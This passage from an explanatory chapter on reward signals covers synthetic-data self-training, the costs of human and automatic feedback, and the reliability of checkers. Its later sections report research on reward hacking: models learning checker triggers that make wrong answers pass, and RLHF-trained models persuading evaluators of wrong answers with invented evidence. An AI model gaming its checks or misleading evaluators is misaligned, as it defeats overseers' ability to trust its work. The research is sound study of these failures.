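Zweiger and colleagues found training with GRPO unstable, so they used the simpler rule in step 4, which trains the model to imitate only the successful outputs. In the earlier example, the successful translation would get a weight of 1 instead of +1.73, and the other three would each get 0 instead of −0.58, so the model would learn nothing directly from them.

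Training is difficult partly because the reward keeps changing. The same model writes the lists and learns from them, so a list that helped an earlier version may not help the current one. The researchers therefore had to score new lists with the current model at each round, and every score required fine-tuning and testing a copy of it.

In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and how fast to train on them. The share of its choices that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings.

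In both experiments, people decided in advance what kind of training data the model could produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead let a newer model write its own instructions for the data. Its best result was 45.1%, higher than with the "list the implications" instruction but lower than the 50.3% from another human-written instruction, which asks for the passage to be reworded in several ways. The model's instructions also quickly became alike, and showing it the best and worst of its past attempts could speed this up. The reward improved the data the model wrote from a given instruction more reliably than it improved the instructions themselves.

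Zweiger and colleagues point out that the writer and the learner in SEAL can be separate models. This version closely fits the running example. A translator would write German sentences, an assistant would train on them, and the assistant's score on a German test set would be the translator's reward.

### One score for thousands of sentences

That plan makes it hard to tell which translations helped and which hurt, a problem SEAL mostly avoided. Each SEAL passage comes with its own questions, so each list gets its own score, whereas an assistant trained on 4,488 German sentences gets one score for all of them. Suppose the translator swapped the cities in 50 sentences and the assistant's slot F1 fell slightly. If every sentence receives that score as its reward, training penalizes 4,438 good translations along with the 50 bad ones. These misplaced penalties would average out over enough datasets,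 but each dataset provides only one score and requires a full training run.

Retraining the assistant without each sentence in turn would show what each one contributed, at the price of 4,488 more runs. Calculus provides a shortcut. Give every sentence a weight in the training loss, set all the weights to 1, and ask how the final score would change if one weight were slightly larger. In Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, that rate of change is the sentence's reward:

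r_i = ∂Φ / ∂w_i, with every weight equal to 1,

where w_i is the weight of example i and Φ is the trained model's score. They call the method the *Dataset Policy Gradient*.

For a single step of plain gradient descent, the calculation is short. Learning from example i moves the assistant's weights by −η·g_i, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on that example and η is the step size. If Φ is the negative of the loss on the German test set, and g is the gradient of that test loss after the step, the reward is

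r_i = η · (g · g_i).

The reward is positive when the weight change that fits the example also reduces the test loss. For example, suppose an assistant has two weights, the test gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.1. A correct translation with gradient (1, 1) gets a reward of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, while a translation with swapped cities and gradient (−1, 0) gets 0.1 × (−2 + 0) = −0.2. Both rewards come from the same training run, and the translator can now learn from each translation separately, with GRPO as before.

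The calculation is harder over many training steps, because a sentence the assistant trains on early affects how it learns from everything later. Thrush and colleagues therefore differentiate through the whole training run. This requires access to the assistant's weights, whereas the search rewards required only the rankings. It also requires a score that changes smoothly. Slot F1 jumps when a prediction flips from wrong to right, so a developer would have to use the loss on the test labels instead.

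The researchers prove that updates based on these rewards approximate the updates from the single dataset score, which are impractical to estimate accurately. The proof assumes that the downstream model trains by plain stochastic gradient descent on a smooth, convex loss. The error bound, of order η^(1/4)·B^(−1/2) + √(ηT), is small when the batch size B is large and the step size η is small relative to 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

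Large language models don't meet these conditions because their losses are not convex. In the experiments, plain gradient descent failed to produce data that achieved the targets. The method worked with Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each step using past gradients, and the researchers conjecture that a similar bound holds for it. The theorem makes the idea reasonable, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

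In each of those experiments, a model paraphrased Wikipedia articles and a second model trained on the paraphrases, but the targets were unusual. One experiment aimed to make part of the second model's weights change in the pattern of a QR code, and the result could be scanned. Others drew the number 67 in the weights, reduced the weights' overall size, or led the paraphrasing model to write a particular 32-character code that appeared nowhere in its prompts. The paraphrases that drew the 67 still looked ordinary. These targets are a strict test of control, because generally good text would not meet them, but they are weak evidence about whether the method can produce useful data.

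A more ordinary target was the second model's loss on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The paraphrasing model received English articles with no mention of translation, but it learned to write in the target language. It did not learn this when the reward was the single dataset score. Training Llama 3.2 on 10 million tokens of the resulting German text reduced its perplexity on a German test from 134 to 64, while training on real examples from the same source reduced it to 44. These experiments did not train an assistant to fill slots or do any other practical task.

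Fan and colleagues used a more practical approximation that takes less compute. They saved the downstream model at several points during training and measured how closely the gradient for each new example aligned with the gradient for a set of validation questions, adjusting for the Adam optimizer. This *influence score* became the reward for a model that writes instructions for generating question-and-answer pairs, with a penalty for malformed pairs.

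An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting humanities data beat versions trained on other public datasets in three of six tests. The medical results need more caution because the researchers calculated influence on the official test questions of MedQA, a medical exam, and then used MedQA as a benchmark. They also found that new examples could closely resemble the validation questions and still be poor training data, which is a reason to measure how examples affect training rather than judge them by their text.

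### What changes from RLHF

The update is almost the same as in RLHF. Ma and colleagues used the earlier RLHF formula, maximising the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, but the reward was ChatGPT's success at answering instead of a reward model's score. A developer can also use GRPO with either kind of reward. GRPO subtracts the group average, which suits reward models particularly well because their scores have no fixed zero.

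The same update rule can still train different behavior depending on the reward. Suppose all four German translations have the cities' tags swapped. An agreement check scores them all 0, so the translator learns nothing. A reward model might score them 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which GRPO turns into +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others, so the translator learns to write better German but still swaps the tags. If all four are correct, the check again gives them equal scores and the translator learns nothing from it, while the reward model can still train it to prefer the most natural translation.

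Unlike reward models, task rewards also need labelled prompts. Tebbifakhr and colleagues needed a correct label for every tweet, and SEAL needed questions and answers for every passage. Cha and colleagues avoided this requirement by generating questions from documents. Uzan and colleagues tried generated queries for their page images. Training on these improved on untrained rewriting by 0.3 points with one search model and 0.9 with another, compared with 4.8 and 4.3 for queries with human labels.

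## What each kind of feedback costs

Human feedback needs little preparation but costs money for every judgment, while an automatic check has to be built first but then costs almost nothing to run. Which is cheaper depends on the number of outputs to judge and on whether a developer can reuse what they have already paid for.

### The break-even point

Let F be the extra fixed cost of an automatic checker, h the price of a human judgment and a the price of an automatic check. The two methods cost the same when the number of outputs is

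F / (h − a).

Suppose a German assistant that can check translations costs $5,000 to build and $0.01 per check, while a bilingual reader charges $1 to judge each translation. The assistant becomes cheaper overall after about 5,050 translations ($5,000/$0.99).

Developers reach that number sooner than they might expect, because they have to judge every translation they generate, not only the ones they keep. Translating each of the 4,488 English requests in MultiATIS++ once falls just short of it. Translating each request eight times, as in CALICO, produces 35,904 translations, which would cost $35,904 to judge with readers and about $5,360 with the checker.

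The $5,000 pays for only one language, though. A developer who needs 1,000 translations in each of five languages would spend about $25,000 on checkers or $5,000 on readers. The formula also assumes both methods are equally accurate. If people must regularly audit the checker, a is higher.

### Reusing a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model scores most of the outputs, so the human labels are a fixed cost too. The table adds two more options to the example, a new reward model fitted to 10,000 comparisons at $1 each and an existing one. Both cost $0.01 per score, and the table excludes the cost of training the new model.

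| Outputs to judge | Readers | Checker | New reward model | Existing reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,010 | $10,010 | $10 |
| 36,000 | $36,000 | $5,360 | $10,360 | $360 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The checker is $5,000 cheaper than the new reward model in every row because the two cost the same per output and differ only in their fixed costs. The checker would lose this advantage if 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the reward model, or if two projects shared it. A free public reward model, like the one Chang and colleagues used, is cheaper than either.

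A developer can also buy fewer labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the comparisons first, and people correct only the ones it probably got wrong. This worked at least as well as having people label everything, and it used only 6 to 7% as many human labels. At 7%, the 10,000 comparisons in the example would cost $700 plus the price of the model's labels, and the reward model would be cheaper than the checker.

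But reward models go out of date. According to the chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Llama 2's developers collected comparisons in 14 stages. A developer who switches to a new translator may therefore need new comparisons, but can keep the same slot labels.

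### Human labour behind automatic signals

A tag count reuses the tags in the English source, but the other two signals usually need labelled German sentences, either to train the assistant that does the checking or to test the finished assistant. If a machine translated the test set, its translation mistakes would count as correct answers.

MASSIVE, the collection of requests in 51 languages, has about 3,000 test requests per language. With five workers per request, each paid an illustrative $0.50 per request, the test set for one language would cost about $7,500, more than the entire checker in the earlier example.

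Before the first translation, FitzGerald and colleagues also had to gather estimates of cost and worker availability for over 100 languages, and a fixed budget limited their choice. They started with five vendors and kept three, tested workers' fluency and ability to spot errors, and ran a pilot in three languages. Once collection began, they monitored workers for machine translation, removed anyone who mostly relied on it, and had other people redo all of that person's work. They do not report what the collection cost.

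Computing was probably a small part of the cost. Tuning a model on the data took less than four days and training it took less than one on a machine with eight GPUs, or at most 960 GPU-hours for all 51 languages. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to at most $2,880, less than half the illustrative cost of one language's test set.

A smaller test set would save money but measure accuracy less precisely. The 95% margin of error on overall accuracy is about 1.7 percentage points with 3,000 requests and about 4 with 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests. With only 500, a developer would have trouble detecting a gain of one or two points, which is all that some filters achieve, although testing two assistants on the same requests helps somewhat.

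MASSIVE is public, so anyone whose assistant handles the same 60 intents can use its test sets for free. A bank that wants its assistant to recognise account types and payment references has to make its own test set.

### What a human judgment costs

Published prices for feedback differ by a factor of at least ten, mostly because they cover different kinds of judgment. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example, citing a 2021 estimate, and annotation by a language model at $0.001 to $0.01.

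*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that human labels on 5,000 TikTok comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, while labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent each. The human labels were about 80 times as expensive per comment. The paper's own figure of about ten times seems to compare total bills for different numbers of comments. At the study's pay rate of £9 an hour, 8.3 cents buys about 25 seconds of work. That may be enough to decide whether a short comment is hateful, but comparing two long answers takes longer.

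The most direct figure for the price of preference comparisons comes from Digital Divide Data, which sells labelling services. It quotes from well under a dollar to several dollars per comparison on general topics, and substantially more for law, medicine or finance. This is marketing material and therefore weak evidence, but the range is consistent with the other figures.

Experts can cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate from job advertisements in October 2026. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to compare two draft contracts, the pay alone is $100 per comparison. A $5,000 checker would break even after 50 comparisons, but nobody knows how to build a reliable one for contracts at that price.

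Large buyers usually pay by contract rather than by label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of a smaller contract, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, at about $500,000. Buyers will probably discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, so a usable label costs more than the contract price suggests. If a third of the labels bought at $1 each were unusable, each usable label would cost $1.50.

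There is no public figure for what the leading labs pay per comparison. The textbook calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and its discussion of synthetic data notes that these labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that total covers many kinds of data, so it is little help in estimating the price of a comparison.

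### What training tasks and environments cost

More is known about the price of tasks for reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. A task has a prompt and a grader, and often runs inside an *environment*, such as a working copy of a website. Barber and Denain drew on interviews and messages from 18 people at labs and at companies that build environments for an article written around the start of 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Most prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task, but a few complex software tasks reached $20,000.

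Environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. But one environment can support hundreds of tasks, and a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

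Much of this money pays for human labour. Interviewees described managing contractors and checking their work as the main bottleneck. One said a grader needs many rounds of revision before models stop finding ways to cheat. If no model can pass a task, another person may have to solve it without help to show that it is possible.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run and that a lab uses the task in five runs, for 320 attempts in all. A $1,000 task then costs about $3 per attempt. That is within the range for a general human comparison, but a person would need much longer than usual to judge a long piece of software work. If an engineer charged $25 to review each attempt, reviewing 40 attempts would cost as much as the task, and a single run produces 64.

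The attempts cost more than the grading. Erdil and colleagues assume 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50 per attempt, $480 per run and $2,400 over five runs. They argue that paying much less than $500 for a task doesn't save money overall, because a bad task wastes the computing spent on it.

Their company sells such tasks, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The $15 is also a retail price, which they defend on the grounds that a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but several months later Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly still reported $2,000 or less. Their argument is a good reason to avoid bad tasks, but paying more for a task does not guarantee its quality.

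Tasks also become less useful as the model gets better at them. Interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. The grader for one task usually can't judge another, so a lab pays the fixed cost again with each new task. Slot filling is cheaper in this respect, because one German assistant can check every request that already has labels.

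Labs also buy recordings of people at work, which can serve as training examples but do not include a grader. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of one user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a full work process. At seven yuan to the dollar, the cheaper records cost roughly $140 to $430, about the same as a cheap training task.

### Computing costs

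Most rewards take very little computing. A reward model runs once per output, and a program can compare an answer with a key almost instantly. SEAL is slower because it fine-tunes a copy of the model on each piece of training data the model writes. Evaluating one piece takes 30 to 45 seconds. At that speed, scoring one output for each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage would take 11 to 16 days.

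The total cost was still small. Zweiger and colleagues tested each list of implications with three fine-tuning runs, and the 750 runs in one round of training took about six hours on two H100s, a type of GPU common in AI data centres. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the round cost about $36, or 14 cents per list. That is less than the $1 for the reader in the earlier example, who would also find it hard to tell which list a model will learn most from. Larger models or longer training would cost much more.

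Scoring whole datasets takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Thrush and colleagues estimate that training with one reward per dataset could take thousands of times more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning for language models. If training a German assistant takes one hour, a group of four datasets takes four hours and allows a single update to the translator. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take more than five months on one machine.

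Their Dataset Policy Gradient avoids this, but tracing each example's effect back through the training run takes a lot of compute. They had to use GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to follow several training steps. With a larger model, they could follow only one.

Fixed downstream systems are much cheaper to learn from. Cha and colleagues report 24 to 48 H100-hours for training a 4-billion-parameter query rewriter, or $72 to $144 at the same assumed price. With eight rewrites for each of 1,609 or 2,980 queries, that is about a cent or less per rewrite, including generating it and updating the model. These figures leave out the cost of the larger models that generated the queries. Because the rewriters were specialised, a company with four search systems would have to pay for four training runs.

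Sometimes a better prompt improves accuracy more than training with feedback does. Zweiger and colleagues' model reached 47.0% accuracy after two rounds of training with a prompt to list each passage's implications. The untrained model reached 49.4% when asked instead to rewrite each passage in a few different ways. Training with the rewriting prompt raised accuracy to 55.3% after one round and 55.6% after two, so the second six-hour round added only 0.3 percentage points.

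## How reliable each signal is

The cost comparison assumed that readers and checkers are equally accurate. Both make enough errors that a developer can't take this for granted, and how much harm the errors do depends on how the developer uses the signal. If a checker accepts 5% of bad translations and a developer uses it to filter a fixed set, 5% of the bad ones get through. If the same checker supplies the reward in training, the translation model adapts to it and may learn to produce the kind of bad translation that the checker accepts. The checker may then accept more than 5% of the finished model's bad translations.

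### How consistent people are

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of human ratings for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In one case, a chatbot answered "Hello" with a routine greeting, and the same person rated that exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

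That example comes from a group of 44 that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such swings are. The second collection is more useful for that. In it, 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI model were. Only three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, which is a small sample, but within those pairs 29.2% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

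The less consistent raters were also more lenient, with harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Because of this, their inconsistency didn't cancel out over many raters, as random inconsistency mostly would. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

There is no correct answer to check a harm rating against, so this does not mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong. The scale may also explain some of the link, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better than another, so a choice between two German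 sentences may be more stable than a harm rating.

Screening out unreliable raters in advance looks difficult. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer would have to measure each rater's consistency by repeating some of the questions.

Another option is to keep every annotator and give disputed judgments less weight. Preference training usually treats a pair of responses the same whether five people split three to two or all agree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of agreement to estimate each person's reliability and the likely true preference together. It then scores each pair as 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote in bits. If all five people are equally reliable, a unanimous vote scores 1 and a three-to-two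 split scores 0.03. The paper's formula turns these scores into training weights between one-half and one, so disputed pairs still affect training. It reports better results than with ordinary DPO.

Both remedies reward agreement, but consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. For example, a reader may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", or never look at the tags in a German translation.

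### Error rates of automatic checkers

An ordinary program is consistent by design, but it can make the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of such mistakes from 58 studies. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers. Format, notation and language cause most of these false rejections.

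Unit tests mostly err the other way, because a few tests can't cover everything a program might do. Language model judges also lean towards accepting. The survey's figures include these:

| Checker | Reported figure | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program, mathematics | 10.4% rejected | Correct answers |
| Answer-matching program, mathematics | 0% accepted | Wrong answers |
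| Answer-matching program, another audit | 38.5% correct | Answers the program had rejected |
| Unit tests, short Python problems | 15.3% accepted | Programs that a larger set of tests rejected |
| Unit tests, software repairs | 28.5% fooled | Tasks that an automated attacker tried |
| Language model judge, mathematics | 33.6% accepted | Wrong answers |
| Language model judge, mathematics | 16.2% rejected | Correct answers |

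These percentages can't be used to rank the checkers because they have different bases. For example, the program that rejects 10.4% of correct answers also rejects every wrong one. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, it rejects 83 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. If only 200 are correct, it rejects 21 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, so 2.5% of its rejections are mistakes, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. The 28.5% for software repairs is the share of tasks for which a deliberate search found at least one bad repair that passed. The 18.6% for human raters isn't comparable with any of the other figures because it measures how much the verdicts depend on who votes.

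These directions of error have exceptions too. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were faulty and rejected the correct repair. When stricter tests rejected Python programs that weaker tests had accepted, only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong on closer inspection.

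As with the tag count, error rates depend on which model wrote the outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without a reference answer, caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a stronger one.

### When errors are random

In training, the important quantity is how much more often correct outputs pass than wrong ones. A single number summarises it:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

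The language model judge in the table passes 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or 0.502. A correct answer therefore earns about half a point more reward on average than a wrong one, while a perfect checker would give it a full point more. For the answer-matching program, J is 0.896.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how J affects GRPO, the group-relative update described earlier. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the reward that correct and wrong outputs share and leaves a difference proportional to J. If J is above zero, the model still moves towards correct outputs, but halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is zero, the model drifts without direction, and if J is negative, it moves towards wrong outputs.

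The checker in the resampling example passed every correct translation and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.7. In theory, training against it takes about 1.4 times as many steps as training against a perfect checker and reaches the same result. Resampling with that checker can raise accuracy only to a certain limit, but training can exceed that limit by making the translator right more often.

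This works only if the errors are random, meaning that the chance of misjudging an output depends only on whether the output is correct. Wrong translations then sometimes earn a reward, but the translator can't make this more likely by producing a particular kind of wrong translation, and the errors average out over many groups.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by flipping unit test results while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. The prediction that the final result would be the same holds less well in practice, because it assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. At a J of 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model finished at 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8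 when there were no errors.

The GRPO formula may explain why false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same J. When most programs are wrong, false acceptances increase the number that pass. GRPO gives each passing program a smaller advantage when more programs pass, so it reinforces the few correct ones less.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Many real errors depend on something in the output, and a model can learn to put it there. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error in a setting where they knew every right answer. Two models learned to add and subtract between three and six decimal numbers, and the researchers built particular faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. Afterwards they solved these shares (in per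 cent):

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
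| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, even when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers. The programming word reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

The difference comes from what the model can control. Early in training, an ordinary answer passes about a fifth of the time, while an answer with the special word always passes. Answers with the word therefore get higher rewards than the rest of their group, and the model writes more of them. Once every answer contains the word, they all pass and all the advantages are zero, so training no longer favours correct arithmetic.

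A high J at the start does not rule this out. If very few wrong answers contain the word at first, the false acceptance rate is close to 0 and J is close to 1. By the end, the checker accepts every wrong answer and J is 0, even though the checker has not changed.

False rejections are less dangerous because a model can learn to avoid them while still being rewarded only for correct answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

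The polite opening was less harmful than the programming word because answers that began politely usually continued with proper arithmetic. Answers with the programming word contained code that the model could not run, followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. If it is positive, training tends to stall at a mediocre level, but if it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, accuracy collapses.

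Two three-word phrases, both with a conditional advantage of about −0.13, illustrate the role of frequency. The first appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start, and making it a trigger reduced accuracy to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9% and disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

The same fault can therefore ruin one model and leave another unharmed. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote the programming word during training, so it never discovered the fault. The trigger also has to work reliably, since the models did not exploit the word when it earned a reward only half the time.

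A checker that makes fewer errors can still train a worse model. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but made the trained models worse, probably because the reward pushed their answers steadily in one direction. Using a perfect checker for a tenth of the steps mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse required using it for half of them.

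These faults were planted in one arithmetic task, although the pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter model. Training can also amplify accidental faults, but it does not always do so. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming problems whose original tests were too weak, and false acceptances did not multiply in any of them. Weak tests accept particular wrong programs for particular problems, so a model probably learns little from them that it can reuse elsewhere. Language model judges are riskier because one trick may work on any question. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses that the judge approved.

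### Testing a checker before training

Judging by the arithmetic results, error rates seem nearly useless for predicting the effect of training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found other measurements that help predict it. Their task uses rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model states the decision and cites the features behind it. The rules have 124,416 possible inputs, few enough for a program to determine exactly which features mattered each time, so the researchers always knew the true score.

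Training on the exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against faulty checkers of the sort a developer might build:

- One checker asked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and ignored unnecessary ones. It reported a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In a typical late answer, the model cited eight features when three would do.
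- Another looked only at whether the decision was right. Nearly every output passed almost at once, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing, and the true score ended at 0.714.
- A third could not tell some similar features apart. It still ranked most explanations in the right order, and the true score reached 0.844, about as high as with exact scoring.

The developer of the first checker would have seen only the 0.940, and a checker's own scores cannot reveal that they are too generous.

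Slot filling has an equivalent of the first fault. If an agreement check rewards a translation when the assistant finds Boston, Denver and Monday in it, but doesn't penalise anything else the assistant finds, a translation with extra cities scores as well as one without them. Slot F1 would penalise the extra cities because they lower precision.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. They also did a short pilot run to see how often every output got the same reward. From these results they could predict which type of failure would occur, but not reliably how large it would be. The checker that tended to score too high did some damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied, and in three of them it was within the margin of error.

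### Wrong answers in the key

Even a perfect checker gives wrong feedback when the answer key is wrong, and researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. Several found that reinforcement learning still works with surprisingly noisy rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Shao and colleagues reported that training only on wrong answers came within 5% of training on correct ones.

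Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the second result and found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Sometimes the original key listed only one of several valid answers, or the checker failed to match equivalent expressions. They removed these examples, 16.4% of the data, and trained a model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and did no better than one rewarded only for presenting an answer in the right format.

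Human mistakes in training data reduced accuracy. In a random sample of 600 questions paired with database queries, from a widely used collection, 372 of the queries were wrong. Five models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original sample than when trained on a corrected version.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error. Reversing rewards at random favours no particular mistake, but Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model they were training, so the answer key rewarded mistakes the model was already likely to make. On a question with a wrong answer in the key, correct answers always fail and some wrong ones pass, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive over the whole dataset.

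The measured losses are also closer to each other than the conclusions suggest. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points, and Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on the same test when half of its answer key was wrong. The models and methods differed, so the similarity may be partly chance, but some of the dispute is clearly about whether to call a loss of that size tolerance or destruction. Shao's result differs because the supposedly wrong data contained correct answers.

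Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Qwen models on MATH-500, where one of them improved by 21.4 points with completely random rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the same model could complete the rest for more than half of the test's problems, which suggests that it had seen them before. Improvement on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that a reward was good.

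For the voice assistant, systematic labelling errors do much more harm than a stray typing error in one label. If the people who labelled the English requests sometimes confused departure and destination, the mistake would carry over to every translation of those requests, and an agreement check would reward the translator for reproducing it.

### Models that learn to persuade people

Human judgment can fail in the same way as a faulty checker, by accepting wrong answers. RLHF rewards a policy for outputs that people are likely to approve, so the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that are persuasive.

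Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the evaluators' errors before and after training (in per cent):

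| Task and training reward | All judgments that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than chance. They spent as much time as before, and slightly more on programs, so carelessness does not explain the errors. The trained models argued more coherently for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read.

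In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests, a weak agreement check meant to imitate how their evaluators worked, so the result is not really about RLHF. Training against this check produced programs that people also found harder to judge, so an automatic reward can mislead people even when no human preference goes into it.

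Later work casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. On those questions, the policy could raise its reward only by being more persuasive.

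Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer policy model but cut the passages again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the models for the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators.

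They don't dispute that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the size of the effect comes from a setup in which neither the policy nor the reward model could check the facts, so it should not be used as an estimate for RLHF in general. The closest parallel in translation is a reward model that is given the German sentence but not the English one. It could reward fluent German but could not detect that the cities had been swapped.

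### Rubrics, between the two signals

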